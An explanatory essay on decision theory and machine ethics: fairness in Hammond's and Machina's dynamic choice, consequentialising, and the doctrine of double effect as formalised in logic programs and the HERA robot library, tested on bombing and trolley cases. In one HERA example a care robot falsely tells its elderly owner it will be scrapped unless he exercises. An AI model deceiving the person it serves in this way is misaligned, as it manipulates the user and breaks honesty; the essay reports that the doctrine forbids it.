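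The economist Peter Hammond holds that preferences like the mother's are irrational. His 1988 paper *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* starts from a principle he calls consequentialism, by which he means that the right choice at a node depends only on the consequences still open from there, not on the rest of the tree. McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) quotes Hammond's conclusion that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour.

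*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage to show what goes wrong when people ignore consequences. A man is buying a car for $2,134.56. He is tempted to order it with a radio, for $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then it occurs to him that he would never pay the extra $93.85 to add a radio to a car he already owned. He would get the same radio for the same money either way, so he realises that he has made a mistake.

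Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, present the core of Hammond's argument with two small trees. Applied to the mother, it goes like this:

1. In the first tree, she only chooses between Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent.
2. In the second tree, a coin toss comes first. On tails, Benjamin gets the treat. On heads, she faces the choice from the first tree.
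3. By Hammond's principle, she is indifferent after heads too, because the same consequences are open to her.
4. If her plans agree with her later choices, she is also indifferent beforehand between planning "Abigail on heads" and planning "Benjamin on heads".
5. The first plan is a fair toss. The second gives Benjamin the treat however the coin lands.

She should therefore be indifferent between a fair toss and giving the treat to Benjamin, but she is not. The requirement that she be indifferent comes from the independence axiom, under which swapping one prize in a lottery for an equally good one leaves the lottery equally good. Anyone who obeys this axiom and some milder conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility.

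Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory with money-pump arguments, in which someone whose preferences violate the axiom pays to end up back where they started. A mother who buys toss after toss is in much the same position. But she keeps buying only if she uses the same ranking after each toss, and Machina denies that she has to.

### Machina's reply: the chance has been used up

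Machina rejects step 3. He argues that the principle assumes what the mother disputes, that one branch of a tree can be valued without looking at the others. In a passage that Gul and Lantto quote, he says that a risk someone has borne but that did not come about is gone in the sense of having been "consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. On this view, the fact that Benjamin had a chance and lost is still relevant after the toss.

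Wakker describes the resulting method, which decision theorists call resolute choice. The mother lists every plan the tree allows, works out the probability of each final result under each plan, picks the best plan and sticks to it. Suppose she has announced that Abigail wins on heads and Benjamin on tails. When the coin lands heads, she still counts the tails branch, where Benjamin would have had the treat:

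| What she does after heads | Abigail's chance, over the whole tree | Benjamin's chance, over the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the treat to Abigail | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tosses again | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Gives the treat to Benjamin | 0 | 1 |

Only the first row gives the children equal chances. This is a good answer to Benjamin, because the second toss looks fair on its own but would raise his total chance to three quarters. It also stops the endless tossing, since the mother never wants to leave her plan.

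The method depends on the announcement, however. Three of the nine plans for the two second choices give each child a chance of 0.5: Abigail on heads and Benjamin on tails, the reverse, or another toss either way. If the mother has not chosen one in advance, each of her options after heads belongs to one of these best plans. She could give the treat to Abigail and say that she would have given it to Benjamin on tails. After tails, she could also give it to Abigail and say that she would have given it to Benjamin on heads. Wakker expects some readers to find such "vacuous promises" unsatisfactory. He treats the mother's announcement as an outside commitment, and notes that other writers want such commitments written into the model. That seems right, since the children can only check a promise she made before the toss.

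Resolute choice is also hard to compute. In principle, every decision depends on everything that could have happened earlier but didn't. Machina suggests ignoring distant events once their influence has faded, but someone has to judge when it has faded.

Gul and Lantto propose a weaker principle as a middle way. An option that was best at the start remains acceptable later if it is still available and no new options have appeared. The mother breaks this rule too. A 50:50 toss was her best option at the start, and she can still have one after heads, but she should refuse it. Gul and Lantto set her case aside in a footnote because it concerns fairness with indivisible prizes and is perhaps less relevant to rational behaviour under uncertainty. That may be reasonable in a theory of investment, but a hospital with one kidney faces this same problem of fairness, since it can't divide the kidney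 and divides the chances of receiving it instead.

Hammond and Machina disagree about whether a chance can be valuable in itself. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) examines the argument that people with preferences like these do badly by their own standards in some series of choices. It concludes that the argument cannot establish irrationality if people value prospects in their own right, and not just for the outcomes they may lead to. The mother plausibly does, since she would have no reason to look for a coin if she only wanted one of her children to have a treat.

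### Broome's repair: a different outcome

In 1991, the philosopher John Broome made a proposal that also blocks step 3 but keeps Hammond's principle. If fairness matters to the mother, it belongs in the description of the outcome. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a different consequence from "Abigail gets the treat", so the choice after heads is not the same as the choice in the first tree. Hammond can hardly object in principle, because he argues that consequences should contain everything the decision maker might care about, as Perea (2025) notes in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*.

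Folding back now works with suitable values, such as 1 if the mother gives the treat away outright, 1.2 if a child wins it in a fair toss, and 0.9 if she ignores the result of a toss. After heads, giving it to Abigail is worth 1.2, while giving it to Benjamin or tossing again is worth 0.9. The first toss is therefore worth 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2, which is more than an outright gift, so she tosses once and stops. But the designer had to choose the 0.9 as well as the 1.2, because if a second toss had counted as just another fair toss, the mother would have had no reason to refuse it.

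Critics worry that a theory allowing such redescription no longer rules anything out. Take someone who chooses an orange over an apple, an apple over a pear, and a pear over an orange. No ranking of the three fruits fits these choices, but a ranking becomes possible if "an orange when I could have had an apple" is a different outcome from "an orange when I could have had a pear". If every difference is allowed to count, no pattern of choice can be a mistake.

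Broome accepts that redescription needs a limit. He would treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Whether someone had a fair chance counts as such a difference, but the day of the week normally does not. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the designer must make the moral judgement before the calculation. A designer who thinks unrealised chances are worthless will leave them out, and expected utility theory will not reveal the omission.

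Bradley and Stefánsson mention a technical problem that Broome himself noticed. Savage's version of expected utility theory requires a person to be able to rank every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, which Broome calls the rectangular field assumption. One such assignment gives "Benjamin wins the treat in a fair toss" on both heads and tails. But if Benjamin gets the treat either way, the toss isn't fair, so the mother would have to rank an option that could not exist.

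This matters a great deal for deriving a person's values from her preferences, as Savage did, because his proof uses those impossible options. It matters less for a program that starts with a finite tree and a list of values, because the program only has to evaluate the branches in its tree.

### Valuing what happens together with what could have happened

Bradley and Stefánsson have a different complaint about Broome's repair. Calling an outcome "fair" does not explain what about the toss makes the outcome better. They explain it with a counterfactual: when Abigail wins on heads, Benjamin would have had the treat if the coin had landed tails.

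They build on the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In Jeffrey's theory, a person gives every proposition a desirability, which is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is given the proposition. Bradley and Stefánsson add propositions about what would have happened. Let H and T stand for heads and tails, and A and B for Abigail or Benjamin getting the treat. B with a small T means "Benjamin would get it if the coin landed tails". With the mother's children in place of their two patients, the toss is worth

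$$\mathrm{Des}(\text{toss}) = 0.5\,\mathrm{Des}(H \wedge A,\ B_T) + 0.5\,\mathrm{Des}(T \wedge B,\ A_H)$$

Giving the treat to Abigail however the coin lands is worth Des(H ∧ A, A_T), where A_T means that she would also have had it on tails. If the two terms in the equation are 1.2 each and the outright gift is 1, the toss is better, because Abigail's getting the treat is worth more when Benjamin could have had it. The toss's value is still an average, no higher than the value of its best outcome.

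The mother thus gives up what Bradley and Stefánsson call ethical actualism, the assumption that only what actually happens matters. Economists have often conflated this with separability, the assumption that the value of what would happen on heads does not depend on what would happen on tails. The economist Paul Samuelson defended separability by pointing out that heads and tails cannot both come up, so neither result should "contaminate" the choice about the other. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this supports ethical actualism but does not by itself establish separability. Somebody might value each unrealised possibility for its own sake, independently of any other possibility. Expected utility theory requires both assumptions.

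They also argue that separability has an implausible implication for belief, namely that learning what would happen under one supposition never changes the probability of what would happen under an incompatible one. Suppose a prize is in exactly one of two boxes, and you are about to open one when you learn that you would win by opening the other. You can infer that yours is empty. If separability rules out this inference, it cannot be a general requirement of rationality.

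In *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, Stefánsson (2015) calls the view that the value of an actual outcome often depends on what could have been "modal consequentialism". This approach is more general than Broome's labels because the same counterfactual propositions represent both the mother's concern for fairness and the regret of a gambler who turned down a sure prize, which is often used to explain the Allais paradox.

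It also gives a reason for refusing Benjamin's second toss. If the mother tosses again when the first toss is heads but gives him the treat when it is tails, he gets it in three of the four equally likely sequences of two tosses. A description that includes what would have happened in the other sequences already contains this imbalance, so the designer does not need a special label for "ignored the first toss", but still has to decide how bad the imbalance is.

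The counterfactuals in the equation leave out how likely each claimant was to win. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time. When Abigail wins, it is still true that Benjamin would have had the treat on tails. If the desirabilities stay the same, the biased toss is worth 0.99 × 1.2 + 0.01 × 1.2 = 1.2, exactly as much as the fair one. Yet most people would say that Benjamin hardly had a chance. The theory allows a defender to add the coin's bias to the propositions, but then the designer is again deciding which features to include in the description. Bradley and Stefánsson say that their explanation is partial, because they do not offer a philosophical account of why counterfactuals have moral value.

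### Can every moral theory become a ranking of outcomes?

Philosophers call the general version of Broome's move consequentialising. One takes a theory in which something other than outcomes seems to matter, such as promises or fair procedures, and includes that consideration in the description of the outcomes. The acts that the original theory permits then rank highest. If this always worked, a designer could use choice trees for any moral theory and would only have to decide what to write at the endpoints.

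Perea gives an everyday example from game theory. You are arguing with your friend Barbara, and you can stay, leave calmly, or leave and slam the door. If you stay, she will either shout or make her point quietly. You have decided to leave, and you would slam the door if you thought she would have shouted, but leave calmly otherwise. A conventional game tree has four outcomes: you stay and she shouts, you stay and she doesn't, you slam the door, or you leave calmly. These outcomes include only what people actually do, so they cannot represent your preference. Perea expands the list to six by splitting each way of leaving according to what Barbara would have done, and you then count as a consequentialist.

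The same enlargement separates an honest toss from a sham. Suppose the mother tosses the coin, it lands heads, and Abigail gets the treat. The record of these actions is the same whether the mother would have given Benjamin the treat on tails or had decided on Abigail all along. Benjamin has a complaint only if she had already decided. To reflect that complaint, the outcome has to include what his mother would have done on tails, which is much harder to observe than the toss.

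Enlarging the outcomes may still not be enough to justify assigning a number to each of them. Perea distinguishes two kinds of consequentialism. Under the weaker kind, a player's ranking of two strategies depends only on how probable each strategy makes each outcome. Under the stronger kind, the player also has a single set of values for the outcomes and ranks strategies by them. The stronger kind implies the weaker, but Perea constructs a three-player game with imperfect observation of past moves in which the weaker kind holds and the stronger does not. With ordinary values, if x beats y by 2 and y beats z by 3, then x must beat z by 5. The weaker kind does not guarantee that strengths of preference add in this way across all strategies at once, and in Perea's game they do not.

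When outcomes are just the actions people take, Perea proves that the two kinds coincide if any of these conditions holds:

- the player has only two strategies;
- everyone observes all past choices;
- there are only two players, and both remember their own past moves and what they knew at the time.

The proof also assumes that the player's preferences have an expected utility representation and that no strategy is at least as good as another under every belief and better under some. A designer therefore has better justification for writing values at the ends of a tree with one machine and one person than with several agents who cannot see what the others have done.

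In *Consequentialize This* (2011), the philosopher Campbell Brown argued that some moral theories cannot be recast as consequentialist. He breaks down the idea that consequentialists maximise the good into three conditions. One, which he calls dominance, concerns how verdicts in different choices fit together. The other two are easier to illustrate.

The first of these is that the ranking must be the same for everybody. A theory might require you to keep your own promise even if breaking it would stop two other people from breaking theirs. A shared ranking that counts broken promises as bad puts one broken promise above two, so it favours breaking yours. Defenders of consequentialising often respond by giving each person a separate ranking, with that person's own broken promises near the bottom. This reproduces the theory's verdict but gives up the idea that there is one good which everyone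 should promote.

The remaining condition is that there are no moral dilemmas, or situations in which every option is wrong. If the mother has promised the treat to Abigail and also to Benjamin, some theories hold that any choice she makes is wrong. But a ranking of her options always has at least one at the top, and a consequentialist must call that option permissible. The consequentialist could count the broken promise as part of each outcome, which would lower all the values, but at least one option would still rank highest.

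## Two bombings and a looped trolley track: a counterfactual test for harm used as a means

The mother's coin toss matters because of what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Other moral distinctions depend on how an outcome comes about. A terror bomber attacks a city to kill civilians and so frighten the enemy into ending the war. A tactical bomber attacks a military target whose destruction will also end the war, and foresees that the explosion will kill the same number of civilians nearby. A choice tree whose outcomes list only the deaths and the end of the war gives both raids the same value, yet many people think only the tactical raid could be permissible.

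The doctrine of double effect is meant to explain the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives and use no more force than they need. The entry quotes four conditions from the New Catholic Encyclopedia. In plain words:

1. The act itself is good or at least neutral.
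2. The agent does not will the harm but only permits it, and avoids it if the good effect is possible without it.
3. The good effect does not come about through the harm.
4. The good effect is important enough to make up for the harm.

An act has to meet all four conditions. A doctor who treated kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine might intend only to relieve the pain, but the act would fail the fourth condition. In traditional Catholic versions, the ban on killing an innocent person as a means is absolute. Secular versions can be weaker, requiring only a stronger justification for killing as a means than for killing as a side effect.

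The second condition is about the agent's mind, and the third is about causes. If-then rules can represent causes directly, but they have no obvious way to represent a state of mind. A programmer would therefore like to test both conditions by checking only the third.

### Running the test on the two raids

Pereira and Saptawijaya propose a test for the third condition. When an agent acts to reach a goal G and the action also has a morally wrong effect E, the test is whether this counterfactual is true: "If E had not happened, the agent would not have reached G." If it is true, E is a means to G and the action is impermissible; if not, E is a side effect and the action is permissible. The programmer has to decide beforehand which effects are morally wrong. Otherwise, amputating a limb to save a life would be impermissible under the test, since the injury is part of the treatment.

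The program for terror bombing has four rules. The arrow means "if".

```
ew  ← ror     The war ends if the enemy is in terror.
ror ← kic     The enemy is in terror if civilians die.
kic ← civ     Civilians die if bombs hit a civilian target.
civ ← teb     Bombs hit a civilian target if the agent carries out terror bombing.
```

The program can use two hypotheses to explain what happened: teb, that the terror bombing took place, and teb*, that it did not. The counterfactual is "If the civilians had not died, the war would not have ended." Its evaluation follows Pearl's three steps:

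1. **Abduction.** The observations are kic and ew: civilians died and the war ended. Only teb explains them, so the program adds teb as a fact.
2. **Action.** The program changes the third rule to `kic ← civ, not make_not(kic)`. The comma means "and". The expression `make_not(kic)` is a switch that blocks the rule when it is on. The program turns it on.
3. **Prediction.** Bombs still hit the civilian target, but nobody dies. No rule now produces terror, so no rule produces the end of the war.

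In symbols, the result is

$$(P \cup \{teb\})_{\tau,\iota} \models \text{not } ew$$

P stands for the four rules, and ∪ {teb} adds the explanation to them. The τ marks the rewriting of the rule for kic, and the ι marks the intervention that turns on the switch. The sign ⊨ means "it follows that", so the whole line means "it follows from the altered program that the war does not end". The counterfactual is true, so the deaths are a means and terror bombing is impermissible.

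For tactical bombing, Pereira and Saptawijaya write three rules:

```
ew  ← mil     The war ends if bombs hit the military target.
mil ← tab     Bombs hit the military target if the agent carries out tactical bombing.
kic ← tab     Civilians die if the agent carries out tactical bombing.
```

The observations are the same, but their only explanation is now tab (tactical bombing). When the program again blocks the deaths, the bombs still hit the military target and the war still ends, so the counterfactual is false. The deaths are therefore a side effect, and Pereira and Saptawijaya conclude that tactical bombing is permissible under double effect.

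That conclusion is too strong, because the program checks only one of the four conditions. It doesn't include the number of deaths or the value of ending the war, so its three rules would be the same if the raid killed a million people to end the war an hour sooner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the customary rules of war also require armies to take all feasible precautions and, if circumstances permit, to warn civilians before an attack. A designer could add all this to the program, but until then the test shows only that the tactical raid does not use the deaths as a means.

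### The looped track

In the ordinary trolley case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. The doctrine of double effect permits this because the one death does nothing to save the five. Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged the doctrine with a variant in which the side track loops back towards the five. Without the man on the loop to stop it, the trolley would go round and kill them. Thomson thought it permissible to divert the trolley here too, and asked what difference an extra bit of track could make.

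Pereira and Saptawijaya model the loop like this:

```
sav ← hit         The five are safe if the trolley hits the man.
hit ← tst, mst    The trolley hits the man if the trolley and the man are both on the side track.
tst ← div         The trolley is on the side track if the agent diverts it.
mst               The man is on the side track.
```

The last line has no arrow because it is a fact. The observations are `hit` and `sav`, and their explanation is `div`. If the trolley had not hit the man, the five would not have been safe, so hitting him is a means and double effect forbids diverting the trolley. For the ordinary side track, only the first rule would change, to `sav ← tst`, because the five are safe as soon as the trolley leaves the main line. They would then be safe even if the trolley did not hit the man, so the test would permit the diversion.

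Pereira and Saptawijaya note that most moral philosophers consider diverting the trolley onto the loop permissible, and that 56 per cent of respondents in a psychology study agreed. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reports that result, from answers given by visitors to a website in 2003 and 2004. Other visitors read a version in which a heavy object behind the man would stop the trolley anyway, so that hitting him was only a side effect, and 72 per cent found that diversion permissible. In two further cases, 89 per cent found it permissible to divert the trolley onto an ordinary side track, and 11 per cent found it permissible to push a man off a footbridge.

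The 16-point gap suggests that the distinction between means and side effects influences some people's judgements. But a majority still accepted using the man as a means, which a strict version of double effect forbids. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern in a larger sample. Averaged across countries, 81 per cent favoured sacrificing one person on the ordinary side track, 72 per cent on the loop and 51 per cent on the footbridge. The order was the same in every country. The 70,000 participants were volunteers, about a third of them young men with a college education, and were asked what the bystander should do rather than what he may do, so the percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable.

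### Kamm's triple effect

The philosopher Frances Kamm tries to reconcile the verdict on the loop with a ban on intending harm. Her doctrine of triple effect distinguishes doing something *in order that* an effect will occur from doing it *because* the effect will occur. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, explains the distinction with Kamm's example of a party. The hosts want to have fun, but they would not give the party if they had to clean up alone. They give it because they expect their friends to feel indebted and help, but not in order to make them feel indebted.

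Kamm thinks the loop has the same structure. The trolley threatens the five from the front, and diverting it removes that threat but creates a new one from behind. The man's presence blocks the new threat. The agent diverts the trolley because it will hit him, not in order to hit him. As evidence, Kamm imagines a case where the trolley would jump over the man unless the agent gave it an extra push. Someone who diverts the trolley need not be willing to give that push. The agent could even divert the trolley and then, without inconsistency, try to pull the man out of the way.

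Pereira and Saptawijaya test for triple effect with a further counterfactual: "If nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him." This counterfactual is not valid in the loop case, because the procedure must first explain the observation that somebody pushed him, and the program has no rule, fact or hypothesis that could explain it. Since the man was already on the track, they conclude that no deliberate action was needed to put him in harm's way, and that triple effect permits the diversion.

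They then change the case so that the loop is empty and the agent pushes a man onto it. The fact mst becomes the rule `mst ← psh`, where psh means that the agent pushes him, and psh joins the available hypotheses. The explanation of the rescue is now div together with psh. If the trolley had not hit the man, the five would not have been safe. If the agent had not pushed him, the trolley would not have hit him. Both counterfactuals are true, so both doctrines forbid this plan. (Pereira and Saptawijaya compare the case to Kamm's extra push, but in her example the agent pushes the trolley, not the man.)

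The programs give the verdicts that Pereira and Saptawijaya wanted, but the question about pushing does not capture Kamm's distinction. Suppose the bystander hates the man on the loop and diverts the trolley in order to kill him, using the rescue as an excuse. Triple effect forbids this, but the four rules are unchanged and nobody was pushed, so the test still permits it. The result also depends on how early in the sequence of events the program begins. If the agent had tied the man to the track an hour earlier and the program began with mst as a fact, the test would permit the diversion.

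Liao doubts that Kamm's distinction applies to the loop. In Kamm's party case, the hosts want fun, and the guests' indebtedness only stops a mess from spoiling it. The agent at the switch, however, wants to prevent any collision with the five, since one from behind would be just as lethal as one from the front, and hitting the man is how the agent achieves this. Liao also shows that people can intend a harm without looking for ways to bring it about. Suppose a party guest's mortal enemy asks him to pass some nuts. The guest notices that the nuts would kill his enemy, and passes them. He intends the death, even though he does no more than etiquette requires and would not try again if the enemy left the nuts alone.

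Even if the hosts don't intend their friends' indebtedness, Liao thinks they may be taking advantage of it. He compares this to inviting a rich friend to an expensive restaurant because the friend will insist on paying. This makes triple effect a doubtful defence of the diversion, since the agent still relies on a man's body to stop the trolley.

### A second cause of terror

The counterfactual test treats a harm as a means only if the goal depends on it. That causes trouble when something else would have been enough to reach the goal. Add two rules to the terror bombing program (the example is the author's own, not Pereira and Saptawijaya's):

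```
ror ← fir     The enemy is in terror if fire destroys the old city.
fir ← civ     Fire destroys the old city if bombs hit the civilian target.
```

If the deaths are blocked while the observations and their explanation stay the same, the bombs still hit the target, fire still destroys the old city, the enemy is still terrified, and the war still ends. The counterfactual "without the deaths, the war would not have ended" is therefore false, so the deaths count as a side effect and the test permits terror bombing. But the bomber may have chosen the target in order to kill people, and may not have thought about the fire at all.

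This is the problem of overdetermination, in which two causes are present and each would have been enough on its own. Pereira and Saptawijaya's forest fire example has the same problem when there is both lightning and a barbecue. Saying that the forest would have burned anyway is correct and harmless, but the same answer about a bombing gives the agent an excuse for a killing that was part of the plan.

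Another of their examples contains a possible repair. Two allied countries, a and b, carry out terror bombing together:

```
ew      ← ror
ror     ← kic(_)
kic(X)  ← civ(X)
civ(_)  ← teb
```

Here kic(X) means that country X kills civilians, and civ(X) that it bombs a civilian target. The underscore stands for any country. Killings by either ally are enough to cause terror, and in the joint operation both bomb civilian targets. If country a had killed no civilians, country b's killings would still have ended the war, and vice versa. Each ally could therefore call its own killings a side effect. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this by putting both countries into the "if" part: "If neither a nor b had killed civilians, the war would not have ended." This is true, so the joint operation is impermissible.

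They justify the wider condition by treating the raid as one action by a single agent. That is reasonable for allies who plan together, but it doesn't cover two countries that bomb the same enemy independently. It also doesn't explain when to combine causes that are not people, such as the deaths and the fire.

The test could drop the appeal to a single agent and allow any combination of events in the "if" part, provided the combination contains nothing superfluous. Without that condition, the tactical raid would fail too, because if no civilians had died and the bombs had missed the military target, the war would not have ended. In the tactical raid, missing the military target is enough by itself to keep the war going, so the absence of deaths is superfluous. In the raid with the fire, the war ends unless both the deaths and the fire are absent, so the absence of deaths is needed and the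 deaths count as a means.

The repaired test correctly classifies the deaths as a means for a bomber who is counting on them. But it gives the same answer for a bomber who wants only to burn the old city and regrets that people will die there, while the original test classifies the deaths as a side effect for both. Both bombers know all six rules and choose the same raid. Double effect distinguishes between them, though it might condemn the second for other reasons. Since the same program represents both bombers, any test that uses only the program must be wrong about one of them.

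### Deaths, or only their appearance

A terror bomber could also argue that the deaths are not his means, because he only needs the enemy to believe the civilians are dead. If they lay motionless until the war ended and then got up unharmed, his plan would work just as well. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to the agent's means that calling them side effects seems absurd, but it is hard to find a principle that rules out doing so.

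In a logic program, whether the civilians' deaths count as a means or a side effect depends on one rule. Suppose `app` means that the civilians appear dead, and `ror ← app` replaces `ror ← kic`. If the programmer adds `app ← kic`, the civilians appear dead because they have died. Blocking the deaths removes both the appearance and the terror, so the deaths are a means. If the programmer instead adds `app ← civ`, the bombing produces the appearance directly. Blocking the deaths then leaves the enemy just as frightened, so the deaths are a side effect.

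The first rule clearly describes a real bombing better, and this is an advantage of the causal test. The bomber can describe his aim as narrowly as he likes, but people in a bombed city still look dead mainly because they are. The test is less helpful when the harm comes after the useful event. On the loop, the trolley stops because it hits the man, and he dies as a result, but the program has no term for his death. If we add the rule `die ← hit` and test `die` instead of `hit`, his death counts as a side effect, because the five would still have been safe if he had been hit but survived. The same is true if the agent pushes him onto the loop, so this version of the test permits the plan that both doctrines are supposed to forbid.

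Pereira and Saptawijaya get the expected verdict because they test the collision rather than the death. The philosopher Warren Quinn's reformulation of double effect would support that choice. Quinn argues that deliberately involving people in something that furthers one's purpose and harms them needs special justification, whether or not the harm itself is useful. Pushing a man into the path of a trolley clearly fits this description, but so does throwing oneself on a grenade to shield others, which most people admire. Quinn permits some such acts but requires a greater benefit to justify them. A program that followed him would have to compare benefits and harms, which the yes-or-no test does not do.

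The programmer's own moral views may also influence which rule or event seems right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people who disapprove of a result are more likely to say that someone brought it about intentionally. Someone who considers a raid wrong may be more likely to write a program that puts the deaths on the path to victory, and the test would then confirm the moral judgment that had shaped the program.

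### Can causal necessity stand in for intention?

According to *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010), people intend an effect if and only if it is their end or they believe it belongs to the causal sequence leading to that end. Anyone who wants to replace intention with causal structure can appeal to this definition, which doesn't require the effect to be necessary. A bomber who expects the deaths to frighten the enemy intends them, even if a fire would have been enough. So if this view is correct, a program should check whether the harm lies on a path to the goal, not whether the goal would have failed without it.

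The definition does refer to what the agent believes, however. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a well-known example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running him over. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) makes a related criticism of Pereira and Saptawijaya's system. Its logic is extensional, which roughly means that swapping two names for the same thing doesn't affect what is true. Intentions don't allow this, since Louis can intend to kill his uncle without intending to kill the pedestrian. The paper's rival formalisation therefore represents intention separately.

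Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs have no separate term for intention, but they evaluate counterfactuals from the perspective of the agent who acts, so one can read the rules as the agent's beliefs. This is a strong assumption about people, but it can be literally true of a robot that chooses its actions by working through these rules. If the robot chose by some other method and a designer wrote the rules afterwards, they are only a hypothesis about why it acted.

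Ward and colleagues propose a definition that uses the agent's preferences as well as its beliefs. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. By this definition, a terror bomber who cares only about ending the war intends the civilian deaths. If the civilians were certain to die even without the raid, the enemy would be in terror and the war would end, so staying at home would be just as good. A tactical bomber with the same aim would still have to fly, because the deaths alone would not end the war.

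The definition also works for the terror bomber who has overlooked the fire. Pereira and Saptawijaya remove the deaths and check whether the war still ends. Ward and colleagues instead suppose that the deaths happen without the raid, and check whether the agent still has a reason to bomb. The deaths would end the war and leave the bomber no reason to bomb, so the bomber intends them, with or without a fire. But a bomber who wants only the fire, and knows that the deaths would cause terror, would count as intending them too. The definition can separate two agents with different beliefs or preferences, but not two who differ only in which route to the goal they rely on.

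It does give Kamm's answer about the party. If the friends were certain to feel indebted anyway, the hosts would still throw the party because staying in would be no fun, so they don't intend the indebtedness. Pereira and Saptawijaya's test would count the indebtedness as a means, because without it the mess would have spoiled the party. On the loop, Ward and colleagues' definition gives different results for different models. With the rule `sav ← hit`, guaranteeing the collision would save the five without any diversion, so the agent intends the collision. If the model instead contains Kamm's two threats, guaranteeing the collision would leave the threat from the front, so the agent does not intend the collision. The programmer must therefore decide between Kamm and Liao before applying the definition.

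A program can also keep a record of how it built its plan. *Counterfactuals in Critical Thinking with Application to Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya's shorter account of the same cases, mentions "inspection points" as an alternative or supplement to counterfactuals. An inspection point checks whether the program has already adopted a hypothesis for some other purpose, but does not adopt it. Any consequence that follows from such a check is a side effect. This could in principle distinguish the two bombers, since the deaths would be a step in one plan and only a side effect of the other. Unlike the counterfactual test, however, this method requires access to the planning process.

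All these proposals assume that intention affects whether an act is permissible, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon denies. In his view, a bad intention can show that an agent reasoned badly, but it does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. If he is right, the causal test does not need to distinguish the two bombers, because their acts are either both permissible or both impermissible. But then Pereira and Saptawijaya could no longer defend the test as a substitute for intention, and would need another reason to treat killing civilians as a means differently from killing the same number as a side effect.

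## The same double-effect cases in other formal systems

Researchers who build double effect into software usually test it on the trolley case, in which a bystander pulls a switch, and the footbridge case, in which the bystander pushes a man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. A system that follows the doctrine should permit pulling the switch but forbid pushing the man. Several systems besides Pereira and Saptawijaya's logic programs do this, but they use different tests for whether a harm is a means to the good outcome, and they give different verdicts when the cases change slightly.

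### HERA: several principles for one model

HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) is a software library for robots. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel want a robot to have several ethical principles, so that it can hesitate and ask a human when the principles conflict. A designer gives HERA a causal agency model, which contains true-or-false variables for actions and consequences, equations connecting them, a utility for each, and a list of what the agent intends with each action. HERA returns a verdict of permissible or forbidden and identifies any conditions of the chosen principle that the action violates.

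The model for the switch has two equations:

```
one dies  := pull
five die  := not pull
```

The deaths have utilities of −1 and −5, and survival has +1 and +5. Someone who pulls the switch intends that the five should not die. HERA can then apply three principles:

- **Utilitarian.** The agent must choose the option with the highest total. Pulling gives −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining gives 1 − 5 = −4, so the agent must pull.
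- **Pareto.** An option is forbidden only if another dominates it, meaning that the other is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Either choice here kills someone who would otherwise live, so both are permissible.
- **Double effect.** HERA checks the doctrine's four conditions and also requires the agent to intend something good. Pulling meets all five.

To test for a means, HERA does much the same as Pereira and Saptawijaya: it sets the bad consequence to false and checks whether the good one disappears. If so, the first is a "but-for cause" of the second. The paper does not model the footbridge, but its format makes that easy:

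```
man dies  := push
five die  := not man dies
```

If "man dies" is set to false, the five now die, so his death is a means of saving them and double effect forbids the push. The other two principles give the same verdict on the push as on the pull, because the totals and the victims are the same.

Lindner and colleagues also apply the doctrine to a care robot that falsely tells its elderly owner it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He exercises and becomes healthier, but double effect forbids the lie because his false belief is what motivates him.

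Their third case is harder to accept. An overloaded boat is sinking, and throwing the biggest person overboard would save the other three. Double effect permits this on the grounds that he would have drowned with the others anyway, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death. Permitting it may well be right, but it is strange to say that the crew did not cause the death of a man they threw into the sea.

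The Pareto principle has a different weakness because it ignores how large a harm is. In another example, a robot must either kill three people or bake a cake, and does not know whether humans think deaths and cakes are good or bad. It starts by treating all four combinations as equally likely. It then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death. Under the utilitarian and double-effect principles, its belief that killing is permissible falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Under the Pareto principle, it falls only from 0.75 to 0.36, because if deaths and cakes are both bad, the principle still permits killing three people, since that avoids the cake.

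### Which dilemmas people find hard

Lindner and colleagues give a psychological reason for including the Pareto principle, writing that it disagrees with the utilitarian principle in exactly the cases that people find difficult. The evidence is a 2017 experiment by Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*. They compared two types of dilemma. In the first, the utilitarian principle requires the agent to act but the Pareto principle also allows refraining. Examples are the ordinary trolley and a dilemma in which doctors can save either a pregnant woman or her triplets. In the second type, both principles require action. The sinking boat is an example, because the man who goes overboard would die in any case. Kuhnert and colleagues therefore predicted that people would find the boat easier.

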